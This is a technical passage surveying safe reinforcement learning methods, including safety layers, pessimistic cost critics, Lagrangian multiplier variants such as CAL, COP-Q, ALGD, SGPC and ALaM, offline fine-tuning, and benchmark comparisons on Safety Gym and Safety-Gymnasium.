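$$a^* = \mu(s) - \left[\frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right]_+ g(s)$$

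Suppose a server room is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and the policy proposes to raise the computing load by 1 unit and cut the fans by 0.5. If each unit of load adds 2 degrees and each unit cut from the fans adds 1, the room would reach 26.5. The fraction is $1.5/5 = 0.3$, so the layer reduces the load increase to 0.4 and the fan cut to 0.2, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 25.

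The formula handles one binding constraint at a time and predicts only one step ahead. In the corridor, it would therefore allow the step from B to C, which is still three cells from the cliff, and would first predict a violation at E. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions can have long-term effects. They restrict the method to physical systems where a correction in one or a few steps is enough, and tighten the limits slightly to allow for inertia.

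They report no violations during training, but they first fit the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, some of which could end in a violation. The claim therefore applies to a system with existing logs, such as a data centre that engineers have run for years.

### Where learned boundaries fail

All these methods except shields learn about danger by experiencing it, though SQRL and Recovery RL move many of the failures to a simulator or a supervised session. A margin also reduces the need for failures, because the agent can learn from near misses. A car that passes 10 cm from a wall records a small margin, whereas a yes-or-no signal would not register the near miss. Even so, the corridor robot has to step on the ice to discover that it is slippery.

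Rare failures are even harder to detect. If an action fails on average once in 1,000 tries, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 tries, and it takes about 3,000 tries without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an episode of 500 such steps has a 39% chance of failure. SQRL's safety proof avoids the issue by assuming that any step into a failure state has either zero probability or a probability above the risk threshold.

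Overestimated risk can also be permanent, because the filter blocks the action and the agent never collects the data that would correct the estimate. An agent that underestimates a risk eventually fails and corrects its estimate. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that never test actions that may be optimal, because their initial beliefs put the risk above the permitted maximum. The conservative critic makes this more likely because it raises the estimated risk of actions with little data.

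Data are usually scarcest near the boundary, because a successful filter keeps the agent away from it. In SQRL, Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately sample actions just below the risk threshold during pre-training to gather data there. SQRL's proof assumes that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later, an assumption that a new task can easily violate. A network may also forget what it learned as new, failure-free experience gradually replaces the old. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists this forgetting among the reasons that learned reachability values offer weak guarantees during online training.

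Finally, an agent may start outside the safe set or leave it by mistake, and then no action passes the filter. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) maximises reward when the HJ value shows that the agent is inside the safe set, and minimises the worst violation when it is outside. A car that can no longer stop before a barrier would then brake as hard as it can. This requires a margin that measures the severity of the crash, because a yes-or-no signal treats a crash at 10 km/h the same as one at 100 km/h.

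## What happens when a learned cost value trains a separate policy?

In continuous control, cost critics are most often used to train an actor, whose actions the agent then runs without further checks. This actor-critic hybrid usually needs much less data than PPO-Lagrangian or CPO, but errors in the cost critic become errors in the policy.

### SAC-Lagrangian

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to SAC. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$, typically a million steps long, and trains on random batches from it. For each recorded step it draws a next action $a'$ from the current actor and computes a target for each critic:

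$$y_R = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{R,i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\Big), \qquad y_C = c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a')$$

Each critic minimises its squared distance from its target. The term with $\alpha$ rewards randomness, which keeps the actor exploring. In *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), the losses for the actor and the multiplier are

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{R,i}(s,a) + \lambda Q_C(s,a)\Big], \qquad J_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[d - Q_C(s,a)\big]$$

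Minimising $J_\pi$ moves the actor's actions in the direction that increases $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$. Minimising $J_\lambda$ raises $\lambda$ when the average estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

The limit has to be on the same scale as the critic's output. A limit of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, if the costs are spread evenly. If a designer compared the critic's output with 25 instead, the policy could incur ten times the permitted cost before $\lambda$ began to rise.

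Because SAC is off-policy, it can reuse a recorded step many times. The table gives an idea of the gain, using Liu and colleagues' results for return and cost on three navigation tasks after 3 million steps, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | CPO | CUP | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 7.1 / 19.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 | 20.6 / 21.3 |
| CarGoal | 12.1 / 29.6 | 17.2 / 11.9 | 34.8 / 25.9 |
| PointButton | 12.0 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 24.4 | 32.6 / 26.9 |

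SAC-Lagrangian earned at least twice the return of either on-policy method. CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so the table compares speed of learning rather than final performance. SAC-Lagrangian was less reliable on some of the running tasks. On HalfCheetah, its cost averaged 195 with a standard deviation of 389.

### How an underestimated cost misleads the actor

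Suppose a robot can cross a room carefully, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, or fast, for a reward of 12 and a cost of 30. The cost limit is 10, but the critic estimates the cost of going fast as 9. The actor then learns to go fast whenever $12 - 9\lambda$ exceeds $8 - 5\lambda$, or when $\lambda$ is below 1. With the correct cost, it would learn to go fast only when $\lambda$ is below 0.16.

The multiplier $\lambda$ makes this worse. It falls because the estimated cost of 9 is under the limit, even though the robot incurs three times the permitted cost in every episode.

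An actor that maximises $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$ over a continuous range of actions tends to find actions whose cost $Q_C$ underestimates, just as a filter over discrete actions tends to pass those whose cost is most underestimated. The actor also supplies $a'$ in the target $y_C$, so the underestimate spreads to earlier states. The reward target uses the lower of two critics, which partly protects it from overestimation, but the usual SAC-Lagrangian has only one cost critic.

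*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) updates $\lambda$ from measured episode costs, which breaks part of this loop. The measured cost of 30 would raise $\lambda$ until it passed 1 and the robot slowed down. The penalty would then be about six times heavier than necessary, and it would apply to every other action too, including those whose costs the critic estimates correctly.

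Experience also corrects the critic eventually, because going fast adds the true costs to the buffer. But 10,000 new steps are only 1% of a million-step buffer, so the correction can be slow, and by then the actor may have switched to another action whose cost the critic underestimates.

Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, found that SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on three of four simulated robots that had to keep below a set speed. They attribute the violations to underestimated cost. An oscillating Lagrange multiplier could produce similar curves. However, a version with more pessimistic cost critics and otherwise the same training settings was safer, which supports their explanation.

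### Pessimistic cost estimates

The most direct remedy is to overestimate cost on purpose. CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If four critics estimate the cost of going fast as 9, 21, 14 and 16, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 4.3. Adding one standard deviation gives 19.3, which is still below the true cost of 30 but above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises.

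A simpler version uses the higher of two cost critics' estimates, whereas SAC uses the lower of two reward critics' estimates. If the cost critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Both versions depend on the critics disagreeing, but critics that learn from the same replay buffer can share an error that does not show up in their spread.

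Pessimistic cost estimates can also be too high. In Li and colleagues' harder navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 10, CAL and the pessimistic version of SAC-Lagrangian both ended with costs near zero and low returns. The critics' estimates differ most for unfamiliar actions, and the overestimates can become permanent, as they can with a safety filter.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), from 2021, is also pessimistic, but about bad luck instead of estimation error. Its cost critic learns the variance of future cost as well as the mean, and the constraint applies to the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a normal distribution this average is

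$$Q_C + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma_C$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the multiple of $\sigma_C$ is 1.75, so an action with a mean cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 4 counts as 12.

This catches policies that look safe on average, but the normal approximation can still miss rare disasters. If an action costs 50 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its mean cost is 5 and its standard deviation is 15. The formula then estimates an average cost of 31 for the worst tenth of outcomes, when the true figure is 50. ORAC, a 2025 method in Li and colleagues' comparison, avoids the approximation by learning the quantiles of the cost distribution. Neither version protects the agent if the critic has learned the wrong distribution.

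### COP-Q: less pessimism about reward

SAC-style methods often treat reward and cost as if both could be at their worst together. COP-Q (Cholesky-ordered projection Q-learning) uses the correlation between their estimates. If the critics that give an action higher safety estimates also tend to give it lower reward estimates, the action is unlikely to be both less safe and less rewarding than the average estimates, so applying a full pessimistic margin to both is excessive.

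COP-Q trains three critics, each of which estimates both reward and cost. Let $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviations of these estimates, and $\rho$ the correlation between safety (minus the cost) and reward. COP-Q then adjusts the averages as follows:

$$\text{add to cost: } \frac{\beta\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\,\sigma_C, \qquad \text{subtract from reward: } \frac{\beta\big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\lambda\rho\big)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\,\sigma_R$$

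The margin for cost does not depend on the correlation, because safety has priority. At $\beta = \lambda = 1$, the margin for reward is $0.71\sigma_R$ when the correlation is zero and $0.36\sigma_R$ when it is −0.41, the average that Li and colleagues measured for a simulated humanoid. A weakness of the formula is that the margin for cost falls to zero if $\lambda$ does, and an underestimated cost can make $\lambda$ fall.

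Li and colleagues first tested COP-Q on robots whose episodes end when they fall. In these tests, safety is a reward to maximise, and the weights are fixed and equal. The humanoid fell in 31 of 1,000 test episodes with COP-Q and in more than 900 with each of the three simpler ways of combining the critics. The one-legged hopper fell 7 times with COP-Q and 16, 19 and 253 times with the simpler methods. COP-Q made little difference for the four-legged ant, which rarely falls anyway.

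On the navigation tasks with a cost limit, COP-Q kept its cost below the threshold and got a clearly higher return than CAL. It also matched ORAC's return on three of the four tasks.

The safety signal in the falling tests combined staying upright with forward speed, so it varied from step to step. When Li and colleagues reduced it to a yes or no for staying upright, COP-Q lost its advantage and became unstable on the hopper and the humanoid. With a yes-or-no signal, the three critics give nearly identical safety estimates, so small errors in the measured correlation cause large errors in the adjustment. Many real safety signals are also yes-or-no.

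### ALGD: a penalty that grows with the excess

CAL also uses an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the linear penalty on cost with a curved one:

$$L_\kappa(s,a) = -Q_R(s,a) + \frac{\big[\lambda + \kappa(Q_C(s,a) - d)\big]_+^2 - \lambda^2}{2\kappa}$$

The actor minimises this expression. The effective weight on cost is $[\lambda + \kappa(Q_C - d)]_+$, so it responds immediately to the estimated excess over the limit $d$, much like the proportional term of a PID multiplier. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and $d = 10$, an action with an estimated cost of 15 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with an estimated cost of 7 gets no penalty.

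*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines this penalty with a more flexible actor, a diffusion policy. SAC's actor usually samples actions from a bell curve. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a bell curve wide enough to cover both sides peaks at the obstacle. A diffusion policy can represent both options separately. It starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, as image generators do with pictures.

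Their method, augmented Lagrangian-guided diffusion (ALGD), trains the policy to choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(-L_\kappa/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. To find the direction for each refinement step, ALGD samples actions near the current one and averages their gradients, weighted by the same exponential. It also averages the estimates of several cost critics, which reduces random errors but, unlike CAL's margin, does not address errors the critics share.

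With diffusion, the ordinary Lagrangian gave an irregular surface with sharp changes near the cost limit, and both the multiplier and the cost fluctuated during training. With the augmented Lagrangian, ALGD met the cost limit on all the tasks tested, and its returns were competitive with those of CAL, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. Adding the augmented penalty to plain SAC brought no consistent improvement, so the flexible policy seems to matter as well.

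The curved penalty can change the optimal action probabilities of a policy that randomises, even at the best multiplier, although Cheng and colleagues state that it leaves them unchanged. In the example above, the action with a cost of 15 has a penalty of 5 under the augmented Lagrangian and 2.5 under the ordinary one, so ALGD would choose it less often. The curved penalty discourages any single action that exceeds the limit, even if the policy's average cost is within it. This is often desirable for safety, but it is a slightly different problem from limiting the average cost.

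The augmented penalty also can't correct a wrong cost estimate. For the robot crossing the room, the estimate of 9 is below the limit, so the effective weight on cost is lower than $\lambda$ when it should be much higher.

### SGPC: a nearby safer action

In SAC-Lagrangian, $\lambda$ falls once the policy is within the limit, and the pursuit of reward can then carry the policy out again. Liu and colleagues add a second pull towards safety that does not fade, the safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC). During each actor update, the method works like this:

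1. Take the actor's proposed action and sample small random changes to it, 15 for running tasks and 63 for navigation.
2. Score each change, and the option of no change, by its size times 0.1 plus the estimated cost above the limit.
3. Use the best-scoring option as a reference action.
4. Train the actor partly on the usual loss and partly on a loss that evaluates the reference action and pulls the actor towards it, with a separate multiplier $\mu$ on the distance.

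If a robot's actor outputs a speed of 2 with an estimated cost of 12, and the cost limit is 10, keeping that speed scores 2. Slowing by 0.2 might reduce the cost to 10.8 and the score to 0.82, so the slower speed becomes the reference. The robot still executes the actor's own action, because SGPC only affects training.

The multiplier $\mu$ grows whenever the reference differs from the proposal, and it never falls. So if the policy later drifts outside the limit, the pull returns at full strength.

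Before choosing references, SGPC also shifts every critic estimate by the difference between the critic's average estimate and the average cost measured in the current round of training. This corrects a critic that underestimates cost everywhere, but not one that underestimates it for a particular action. Liu and colleagues call the shift a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time.

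The table compares three versions of SAC, which use an ordinary multiplier, a PID multiplier and SGPC. Each entry again gives return and cost, and the cost limit is 25.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,618 / 27.9 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,521 / 3.0 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
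| CarGoal | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| PointButton | 32.6 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 22.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

SGPC was the only one of the three methods to stay within the cost limit on every task, and its return was also far higher on Ant and Walker2d. On the navigation tasks it used only about half of the permitted cost and gave up some return, as expected with a multiplier that never falls.

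The term that pulls the policy towards the reference seems to account for most of the method's return. Without it, return on Walker2d fell from 2,831 to 861. The method's sensitivity to its settings is harder to judge. On Hopper, evaluating 16 options gave a cost of 4.0, 64 gave 41.9, and 1,024 gave 1.0. The result for 64 options had a standard deviation of 72, so it may come from one or two bad training runs, but it also shows that the method can still fail.

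### A multiplier for every state

A cumulative constraint has only one limit, so a single $\lambda$ is enough. A state-wise constraint sets a limit in every state, and each limit needs its own multiplier because a shared one would be too high on open floor and too low beside a staircase.

There are infinitely many states in continuous control, so feasible actor-critic (FAC), from 2021, trains a neural network that takes a state and outputs $\lambda(s)$. The network's parameters $w$ follow the gradient

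$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[(V_C(s) - d)\,\nabla_w \lambda_w(s)\big]$$

which raises $\lambda$ where the expected future cost is above the limit. The training of FAC oscillates noticeably. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a network makes the familiar lag of the multiplier worse.

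A network gives similar outputs for similar states, so a late or excessive correction at the edge of a staircase also raises the penalty on the safe floor nearby. The policy then changes in both places. As the policy changes, it visits different states, and the network may lose a correct penalty for a hazard that no longer appears in its recent training data.

The size of each correction is also wrong. Suppose the network produces a positive multiplier by computing $\lambda = e^w$. If the cost is 1 above the limit and $\eta = 0.1$, an ordinary update would add 0.1 to $\lambda$ whatever its value. The gradient update on $w$ raises $\lambda$ by only 0.001 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, but by more than 1 when $\lambda$ is 3, so large multipliers overshoot.

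Zhang and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) separates the calculation of the new multiplier from the training of the network. Writing $F(s)$ for the expected future cost above what is allowed, it first computes the value that an exact update would give:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \kappa F(s),\, 0\}$$

It then trains the network to match these targets by ordinary regression. For example, a multiplier of 2 with $\kappa = 1$ and an excess of 0.3 has a target of 2.3, regardless of how the network represents the multiplier. The policy loss also applies the augmented penalty separately in each state, so the policy responds to an excess before the network's output reaches the target.

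The SAC-based version uses the higher of two cost critics and updates the multiplier network once every 200 policy steps. The penalty factor $\kappa$ grows by 1% when violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. Zhang and colleagues allow an expected future cost of 0.1 in each state to avoid an overly cautious policy. If the allowance were zero, the targets could never fall, because costs are never negative.

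On eight simulated tasks, ALaM had the best combination of return and cost among eight methods, including SAC with an ordinary, PID or augmented multiplier. Replacing the regression with the usual gradient update brought back larger oscillations, which supports the explanation about step size.

The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As a robot moved faster, the penalty rose around an obstacle, because the robot needed more distance to brake. The penalty fell inside the obstacle, because the robot would leave sooner. FAC's network, by contrast, gave a high penalty almost everywhere at high speed.

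Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimum, but the proof assumes that the networks are exact and that expected reward is concave in the policy. The concavity assumption is false for most tasks, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A designer can avoid unsafe exploration by training only on recorded data. But this removes the main safeguard against underestimated costs, which is that the agent tries the action and observes the true result. If no one in the data drove fast through a doorway, the cost critic's estimate for doing so is a guess, and training will push the actor toward actions whose costs are guessed too low.

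Methods for this setting differ in how they deal with actions that are absent from the data:

- BCQ-Lagrangian trains a generative model of the recorded actions and chooses only among actions close to what that model produces. BEAR-Lagrangian instead penalises the actor for moving away from the recorded actions. Both then add a Lagrange multiplier for cost.
- Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) assigns a high cost to absent actions, so that the agent treats them as unsafe.
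- COptiDICE works with occupancy measures. It learns how much more or less often the best policy within the limit would take each recorded step, and then imitates the data with those weights.
- The constrained decision transformer learns to predict the next action in a recorded episode from the reward and cost that followed. At run time the designer supplies the desired totals.

CPQ is the closest of these to SAC-Lagrangian. Chen and colleagues give its cost loss as

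$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - c - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_C(s',a')]\big)^2\Big] - \psi\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]$$

where $\nu$ generates actions unlike those in the data. Minimising the second term raises their cost. CPQ then ignores every action whose estimated cost is over a threshold, both when it updates the reward critic and when it trains the actor. In this form, nothing in the loss limits how high the cost of an absent action can rise, except that the same network must also fit the recorded actions.

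DSRL is the standard benchmark for such methods, with datasets from simulated robots and vehicles. Chen and colleagues trained CPQ on six of its tasks with a cost limit of 20, mixing in data from a random policy. The resulting policies met the limit on four tasks, but their cost was 39 on AntCircle and 72 on CarRun. BEAR-Lagrangian met the limit on both tasks they tried it on, BallCircle and CarRun. Its reward on BallCircle was 394, compared with 166 for CPQ. On CarRun its reward was only 270, while CPQ reached 544 by exceeding the limit. So although training without exploration is safe, the finished policy can still exceed the limit.

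### Fine-tuning an offline policy online

Chen and colleagues found that starting from an offline policy and improving it with a little real experience often works badly. The table gives return and cost after 500 updates of three episodes each (4,000 updates for HalfCheetah), with a cost limit of 20. "Direct" means that SAC-Lagrangian continues from the networks that CPQ trained. Marvel is Chen and colleagues' method.

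| Task | Offline policy | Direct | From scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 177 / 18.5 | 242 / 10.9 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 132 / 23.0 | 315 / 5.6 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 142 / 24.1 | 115 / 12.7 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 391 / 16.9 | 294 / 7.2 | 548 / 18.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,074 / 28.8 | 1,545 / 20.0 |

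Direct fine-tuning lowered the return on three of the five tasks. On BallCircle and BallRun, training the agent from scratch would have worked better.

One cause is the offline cost critic. Most recorded steps have zero cost, so the critic assigns familiar actions a very low cost, while offline training deliberately makes it assign unfamiliar ones a high cost. The actor then keeps to familiar actions, even when it is well below the cost limit and could earn more reward with others. Chen and colleagues compared the critics' ranking of actions in the dataset with the totals that followed. On CarRun, the rank correlation for cost was −0.43, so the critic tended to rank lower-cost actions as higher-cost.

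The multiplier $\lambda$ causes a separate problem. On BallCircle, offline training with BEAR-Lagrangian ended with $\lambda$ at about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. At 1,500, avoiding one unit of cost is worth more than twice the reward of the best policy in the table. Starting $\lambda$ at zero instead lets the cost climb far above the limit before $\lambda$ grows large enough to control it.

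Marvel corrects the critics before the agent takes any new steps. It keeps the offline policy fixed and retrains both critics on the same dataset with ordinary Bellman targets, without the penalty on actions absent from the data. It also adds a small bonus for randomness to encourage exploration later. Retraining raised the rank correlation for cost from −0.43 to 0.49 on CarRun and from 0.17 to 0.83 on BallCircle. During fine-tuning, a PID controller sets $\lambda$ from measured costs, and its gains grow when the cost is over the limit and shrink when it is under.

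The method worked less well with either the controller or the retrained critics alone. With only the controller, the agent improved as little as with direct fine-tuning, and with only the retrained critics, the cost took much longer to fall. On BallCircle, retraining only the reward critic gave a return of 365, and retraining both critics gave 511. Adding the bonus for randomness raised the return to 604.

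The retrained critics are still unreliable for actions missing from the dataset. Marvel's error bound assumes that the dataset covers everything the offline policy does, and Chen and colleagues found that estimates outside the data tended to be too optimistic. They regard this optimism as useful because it makes the agent explore, but it can also cause a spike in cost at the start of fine-tuning, when the agent is already acting in the real environment.

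## Which methods do better when they are tested side by side?

Most experimental results on safe reinforcement learning come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with older ones. The studies below run many methods, or many settings of one method, on the same tasks. PPO-Lagrangian usually meets the cost limit more often than CPO, but the ranking can change with the code, the task and the limit. None of the studies includes a constrained DQN.

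### What to measure

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring the final policy's return, its cost compared with the limit, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) use the same three measurements in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. The cost rate is needed because many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only at convergence, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A robot trained with such an algorithm can therefore collide thousands of times before it learns a safe policy.

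If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode was exactly at the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate does not show oscillation. A run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25.

A fair comparison should also include the number of training steps. A cost rate of 0.03 over 35 million steps adds up to 1,050,000 units of cost, but a rate of 0.05 over 3 million steps adds up to only 150,000. On a physical robot, the faster learner would do far less damage despite its higher rate.

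Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet the limit, one ranks above another if it is better on either return or cost rate and no worse on the other. This can leave two agents unranked relative to each other. Even a small violation lowers an agent's rank sharply. With a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 25.5 ranks below an agent that never moves.

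The limit must also be achievable, because the ranking rule cannot separate methods if none of them can meet it. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* describes a Safety Gym task, PointGoal2, where even an agent trained only to reduce cost did not become safe.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues ran their comparison on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite they built because earlier papers had used different tasks and procedures. It has three simulated robots: a point that turns and moves, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Combining the three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles gives 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe path.

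Every step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1. Researchers using the suite choose their own cost limit, and 25 per episode became common. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), for example, uses this limit on every task.

The table gives Ray and colleagues' results at the end of training, averaged over the 18 tasks and three runs per task. All values are relative to unconstrained PPO, and "violation" is the cost above the limit.

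| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO kept most of PPO's return but also more than half of its constraint violation. The two Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the violation but lost at least two thirds of the return. Both beat CPO under the ranking rule if their small remaining violations are treated as noise. Neither Lagrangian method beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return but also a higher cost rate.

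Ray and colleagues called CPO's poor result surprising. Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017, but on different tasks and mostly with an added safety margin. In a later test reported in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four tasks, which the paper attributes to CPO's approximation errors. CPO also earned the highest return on two of those tasks, as one would expect from a method that exceeds the limit.

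### Safety-Gymnasium and the effect of code

Safety Gym is no longer maintained, and most current research uses its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the original tasks, released a library of 16 algorithms called SafePO, and compared it with older implementations of the same algorithms. The table gives the final cost divided by the limit of 25, so values above 1 violate the limit.

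| Task | CPO, OpenAI code | CPO, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI code | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| CarGoal | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| PointButton | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| PointGoal | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

CPO exceeds the limit on all four tasks with both OpenAI's code and SafePO's, so a flaw in OpenAI's code cannot fully explain CPO's poor result on Safety Gym. But the size of the violation depends heavily on the code. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian is safer than CPO with OpenAI's code but less safe with SafePO's. CPO's return also varies with the code. On PointButton, it was 70% of PPO's return with OpenAI's code and 12% with SafePO's.

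Ji and colleagues then ran eight constrained single-agent algorithms on 26 tasks. Twenty are navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym, and in the other six a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. The next table shows the number of tasks on which each method's final cost was within the cost limit, and the median return on the navigation tasks, with PPO's return set to 1.

| Method | Navigation tasks within limit (of 20) | Median navigation return | Speed tasks within limit (of 6) |
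|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.26 | 5 |
| CUP | 11 | 0.25 | 6 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 9 | 0.12 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0.25 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 0.57 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.66 | 4 |
| RCPO | 7 | 0.55 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0.30 | 5 |

PPO-Lagrangian is still the most reliable method on the navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit no more often than CPO, although it had the smallest violation on Safety Gym. Methods with a multiplier are therefore not always more reliable than CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and RCPO had the highest median returns, but all three broke the limit on more than half of the navigation tasks, so their returns came partly from exceeding it.

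Most of the methods did about equally well on the speed tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% and its return by 45%. Ji and colleagues link the larger differences in navigation to its random layouts, which also make the cost oscillate more. During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above or far below the limit more often than CPO's. A PID multiplier made large violations rarer, but in navigation the final policies trained with it exceeded the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian's.

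### Constraining the update or the action

Safety Gym and SafePO compare policy-based methods with each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) come closer to comparing the two approaches in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, because two of their methods change the agent's actions and two train the policy with a multiplier. They built every method on the same off-policy algorithm, TD3, and ran each one five times on six tasks.

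The aim was a final policy that never incurs a cost. An unsafe step costs 1, and all methods use a threshold of 0.1. For a cost critic with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted cost exceeds this threshold if a violation is certain to happen within about 229 steps. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps under the final policy.

| Task | TD3 | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC |
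|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 1.1 |
| Pole on a cart | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone on a set path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

FAC, which learns a separate multiplier for each state, did best overall. Over all of training, it had the lowest cost rate of the four constrained methods on every task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety layer and Recovery RL are comparatively ineffective. They attribute this to the safety layer's one-step linear prediction and to errors in Recovery RL's safety critic.

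There are exceptions, though. Recovery RL was the safest of the four on the pushing task, and the ordinary Lagrangian method was the worst on the speed task. There, the Lagrangian method averaged 8% unsafe steps over training but ended at 27%, an increase that the cost rate alone would not show.

The shared set-up also put the two action-changing methods at a disadvantage. Both were designed to learn from data collected beforehand, but here they had to learn during the first fifth of training, before they began to intervene. Giving every method the same data makes the test even but removes the main benefit of such methods.

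Zhang and colleagues also propose a method of their own, the unrolling safety layer (USL), which constrains both the update and the action. During training, a fixed penalty on estimated cost above the threshold shapes the actor. When the agent acts, up to 20 small gradient steps move the proposed action towards a lower estimated cost. Switching off one part at a time gives the most direct test of the two approaches in these studies. On the speed task the results were:

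| Version | Unsafe steps (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training and correction of actions | 0.6 | 966 |
| Penalty only | 5.1 | 1,016 |
| Correction only | 38.9 | 989 |
| Neither | 95.3 | 1,382 |

The penalty alone was much safer than the correction alone, and the combination was safer still. An actor trained only for reward proposes actions that would take it far above the speed limit, and these may be too far from any safe action for small corrections to reach one. On the drone task, where the proposals were closer to safe ones, either part alone brought the unsafe steps below 1%. But the version with only the correction had a return of 212, compared with 242 for the other two constrained versions.

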